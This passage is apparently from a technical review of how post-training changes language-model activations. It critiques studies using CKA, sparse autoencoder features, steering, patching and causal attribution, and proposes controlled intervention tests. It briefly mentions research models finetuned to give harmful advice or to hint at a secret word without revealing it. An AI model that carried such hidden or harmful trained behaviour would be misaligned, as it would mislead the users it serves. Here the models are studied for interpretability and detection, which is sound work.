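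The theorem compares two tasks for one model, whereas a base-instruct comparison involves two models. It also concerns future updates, so it does not prove that two checkpoints with a CKA of 1 behave differently. A simpler example shows that they can. If a model's output matrix is separate from its input embeddings, the rows for "yes" and "no" in that matrix can be swapped. On any given text, the activations at every layer stay the same, but the two words exchange probabilities. Both arguments show only what is possible, so evidence that small differences matter in practice has to come from trained models.

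### An average shift that reveals the training topic

The clearest evidence comes from models finetuned on a narrow topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 such models, built from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it. The last had learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers.

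The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after it was fine-tuned. They subtracted the middle-layer activations before fine-tuning from those after, then averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into tokens, and many still matched the training topic. For the cat model, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens.

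They also added the average difference, multiplied by a constant, to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model included cats in it, and a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling risk to increase returns. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used these outputs to guess what each model had learned. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general topic as an investigator that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

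At a fixed token position, the average difference between two checkpoints' activations is the same vector for every text, so CKA's centring removes it. This average can be readable even when it is much smaller than the differences between individual texts, because averaging over 10,000 independent texts reduces unrelated variation by a factor of 100.

Steering with the average difference shows what the direction means, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly the model normally relies on it. The researchers chose the largest multiplier that still gave coherent text, which may have made the shift far larger than the one training produced. Removing the shift at its natural size is a better test. When the researchers did this, the model performed worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, so the shift does affect the outputs.

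These traces may be much weaker after ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that they may be a form of overfitting, because every training example shares the same topic. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, although sometimes the model then learned the fine-tuning objective less well. Post-training for an instruct model already covers many topics, and the researchers warn against treating narrow fine-tunes as realistic substitutes for it. A shared chat format might still leave an average shift, but these experiments do not test that.

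### Sparse features that change while the cosine stays high

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for hidden changes. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many features respond to a recognisable topic or format. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks, then compared each token's activations before and after training, first as raw vectors and then as lists of 262,144 features from an autoencoder trained on the original model.

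| Fine-tuning task | Raw cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide a substantial change in meaning. (For MultiNLI at layer 22, the introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557.)

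A raw cosine of 0.960 indicates a larger change than it might seem. If the two activations have equal length, their difference is 28% as long as either one. The cosine is also below the anisotropy of 0.982 that Jeong found for the same model. This comparison is rough because the layers and inputs differ, but it suggests that a token's activations before and after fine-tuning can be less similar than those of two unrelated inputs.

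The low feature cosine is also hard to interpret, because each feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose four features have a threshold of 1, and training changes their inputs from (1.05, 1.10, 0.95, 0.90) to (0.95, 1.10, 1.05, 0.90). The inputs before and after training have a cosine of 0.998. The features themselves change from (1.05, 1.10, 0, 0) to (0, 1.10, 1.05, 0), which have a cosine of only 0.52. Any small disturbance could have this effect, even one unrelated to the task. The autoencoder also subtracts a fixed offset before computing the features, which may remove part of what keeps the raw cosine high.

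The study needs a matched random perturbation to separate these explanations. A researcher could add to each original activation a random vector of the same length as the change from fine-tuning, then recompute the features. If their cosine with the original features also fell to about 0.56, noise would change the features as much as fine-tuning does. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning would have changed them far more than a random change of the same size.

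The changes during training give mixed evidence on whether the thresholds only amplify noise. For MultiNLI at layer 22, one minus the raw cosine grew by 38% between 400 and 2,000 training examples, while one minus the feature cosine grew by 70%. If the thresholds only amplified noise, the second increase would probably not be larger than the first. For WildJailbreak, however, both grew by about a quarter.

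The experiment covers one training run per task, so it does not show how much the feature scores vary between seeds. It also starts from an instruct model, so the scores reflect further fine-tuning on a narrow task and may not apply to the change from a base model to an instruct model.

Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers more than late ones, citing 30 altered features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These counts follow from the method, which lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The feature cosines in the table show the opposite pattern, with a much larger drop at layer 22.

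### Directions that turn or shrink

Post-training can preserve a distinction between inputs but change the direction that encodes it. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. At each of the 28 layers, Nabi subtracted the average activation for 200 factual questions from the average for 200 maths problems to get a direction that separates the two groups.

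The cosine between this direction before and after GRPO averaged 0.453 across layers, with a minimum of 0.173. Yet a linear classifier trained on the new activations still separated maths problems from factual questions with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.75% before GRPO. The AUROC, the probability that a random maths problem scores higher than a random factual question, was 1.00 in both models.

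Refitting a classifier after training can show that the distinction is still present, but not whether the old direction still separates the two groups. The low cosine of 0.453 between the old and new directions does not settle this either. If the groups are six standard deviations apart along the new direction and have the same spread along the old one, they would still be 2.7 standard deviations apart along the old direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.97. Applying the old direction to the new model without refitting would test this directly.

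The cosine of 0.453 is well above the value for two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, which is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, so much of the old direction survived. Two methods of finding the direction in the same model gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.85, although both separated the groups perfectly. Part of the apparent movement may therefore arise because many directions work equally well. Nabi notes that a comparison with directions unrelated to the task would be needed to tell whether the task direction turned more than the rest of the representation.

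The two models in this pair differ considerably, with an average cosine of only 0.489 between their last-layer activations for the same prompt. Nabi did not train the second checkpoint and makes no claim about its training settings, so we cannot confidently attribute the change to GRPO. The change is also surprisingly large given how little reinforcement learning moved the weights in *PRISM*. The classifier may rely on vocabulary, since a simple word-frequency classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991 on the same prompts. The study does show why preserving information is different from preserving the direction that encodes it. CKA cannot test whether the direction is preserved because it ignores rotation.

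A direction can also stay fixed while the inputs move closer together along it. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, measured the positions of 84 prompts along one political direction at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their standard deviation fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the instruct model, which reduced the variance to about 9% of its original value. If a direction held 1% of the variance in the earlier example, the same reduction would leave CKA above 0.9998.

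Tam found the direction by training a classifier only on the instruct model, and warns that positions along it in the base model may not have a political meaning. The prompts therefore became less spread out along this direction, but political differences may not have shrunk by the same amount. Measuring the spread along random directions would show whether the prompts became less spread out overall.

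### Large changes that may not matter

A large internal change does not necessarily explain a change in behaviour either, because the direction that changed can have a gain close to zero, as the entropy curve did in G. and Lindsey's chat experiments.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared where models change with where the computation for a task takes place. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find important parts of each fine-tuned model, they estimated how much the task score would change if each connection between components carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The estimate for a connection is

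$$S=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\langle\nabla_a L,\;a(x)-a(x')\rangle\right]\right|$$

where x is the normal input, x′ the corrupted one, a the activation that the connection feeds, and L the task score. The gradient plays the role of the gain, so S is a gain multiplied by a change.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers whose attention patterns changed most. Activations changed most in the last layers, as in Billa's experiments. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

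They tested their estimates by replacing the signals on the 400 highest-ranked connections with those from corrupted inputs. Across 12 combinations of model and task, performance fell by 79% to 86%. Replacing the same number of random connections, averaged over 20 seeds, reduced it by 44% to 67%. The ranking therefore identifies important connections, but disturbing almost any 400 connections also greatly reduces performance. Without the random control, a drop of 80% would look like much stronger evidence for the ranking. However, the control matches only the number of connections. The highest-ranked ones may carry larger changes in signal, so a stricter control would also match the size of the disturbance.

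The estimates measure how much each part of the model matters for the task, not how much the changes made by fine-tuning matter. A connection may have been essential before fine-tuning and barely changed during it. A layer with a low score on the task may have changed in a way that matters for another behaviour. To show that a particular change has no effect, a researcher has to undo it and check that the new behaviour remains.

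### Testing the difference between two checkpoints

Activation patching can test a change between checkpoints directly. The researcher runs the same text through both models, replaces some of one model's activations with the other's, and then runs the remaining layers. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) did this with the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It used 80 prompts, each with one response that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and measured the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

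Putting the instruct model's activations into the base model raised this difference, with the largest effect in the middle layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated in a few middle layers, but the evidence is weak. A patch at layer 8 also carries the effects of training on earlier layers, so its effect can't be attributed to layer 8 alone. If the patch replaces a layer's whole output at every token, a patch at the last layer should almost reproduce the instruct model, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. Chaudhury nevertheless found little effect in late layers. Either the patches covered less than the whole output, or the instruct model's preference for the chosen responses was not much stronger than the base model's. In the second case, the large middle-layer effect would come from combining two mismatched models.

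A regression in the same study has a similar problem. It predicts the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, and only layer 8 has a nonzero coefficient. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation, but the coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 was associated with a smaller improvement.

Another test kept only the four largest components of the instruct model's activations and reproduced the full effect. According to the text, these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table lists a ratio of 0.986. If they hold nearly all the variance, the effect lies in the directions that CKA measures well.

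A more specific test isolates one direction. Let δ be the instruct model's activation minus the base model's activation on the same token, let v be a direction of length 1, and let c = v·δ be the size of the difference along v. The researcher then makes two changes at that layer:

$$\text{add to base: } h_{\text{base}}+c\,v\qquad\qquad \text{remove from instruct: } h_{\text{instruct}}-c\,v$$

Both changes use the difference at its natural size. If y measures the behaviour, the share of the behavioural change that adding the direction reproduces is

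$$\frac{y_{\text{base with direction added}}-y_{\text{base}}}{y_{\text{instruct}}-y_{\text{base}}}$$

The candidate v could be the average difference, as in the work on narrow fine-tuning, or one of the main directions along which δ varies. A few candidates may be enough in early layers, since Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 79% of the variance in the change at layer 7 after training on MultiNLI. For a quick first screen, the researcher can multiply the gradient of y by the difference, as in the formula from Li and colleagues, and keep the directions with the largest predicted effects. The researcher should use separate texts to choose v and to test it.

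The next step is to repeat the procedure with cw in place of cv, where w is a random direction of length 1. If fewer than 5% of, say, 200 random directions have an effect as large as that of v, the effect is unlikely to come from disturbance alone. However, almost any meaningful direction will pass this test, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the direction that a later layer reads.

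Two stricter controls use directions that are more likely to affect the model's output. One is a random mixture of the differences δ from many texts, rescaled to the same size, which tests whether v has a larger effect than other directions that post-training changed. The other is the average difference produced by a random fine-tune, also rescaled, which tests whether the effect is specific to post-training. The researcher should also measure an unrelated ability under every intervention, because a direction that impairs the model generally does not explain one behaviour.

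| Adding v to the base model | Removing v from the instruct model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the new behaviour | Restores the old behaviour | The difference along v carries the behaviour, and the base model's later layers can already read it |
| No effect | Restores the old behaviour | The difference is necessary, but training also had to change the later layers |
| Produces the new behaviour | No effect | The difference is sufficient, but the instruct model has another route to the same behaviour |
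| No effect | No effect | The difference along v does not carry the behaviour by itself on these texts |

If neither change has an effect, several directions may still act together. The researcher can test this by patching the whole of δ at that layer. If the full patch also leaves the base model's behaviour unchanged, the cause is probably in the weights of later layers. The researcher can look for it by copying those weights from the instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time.
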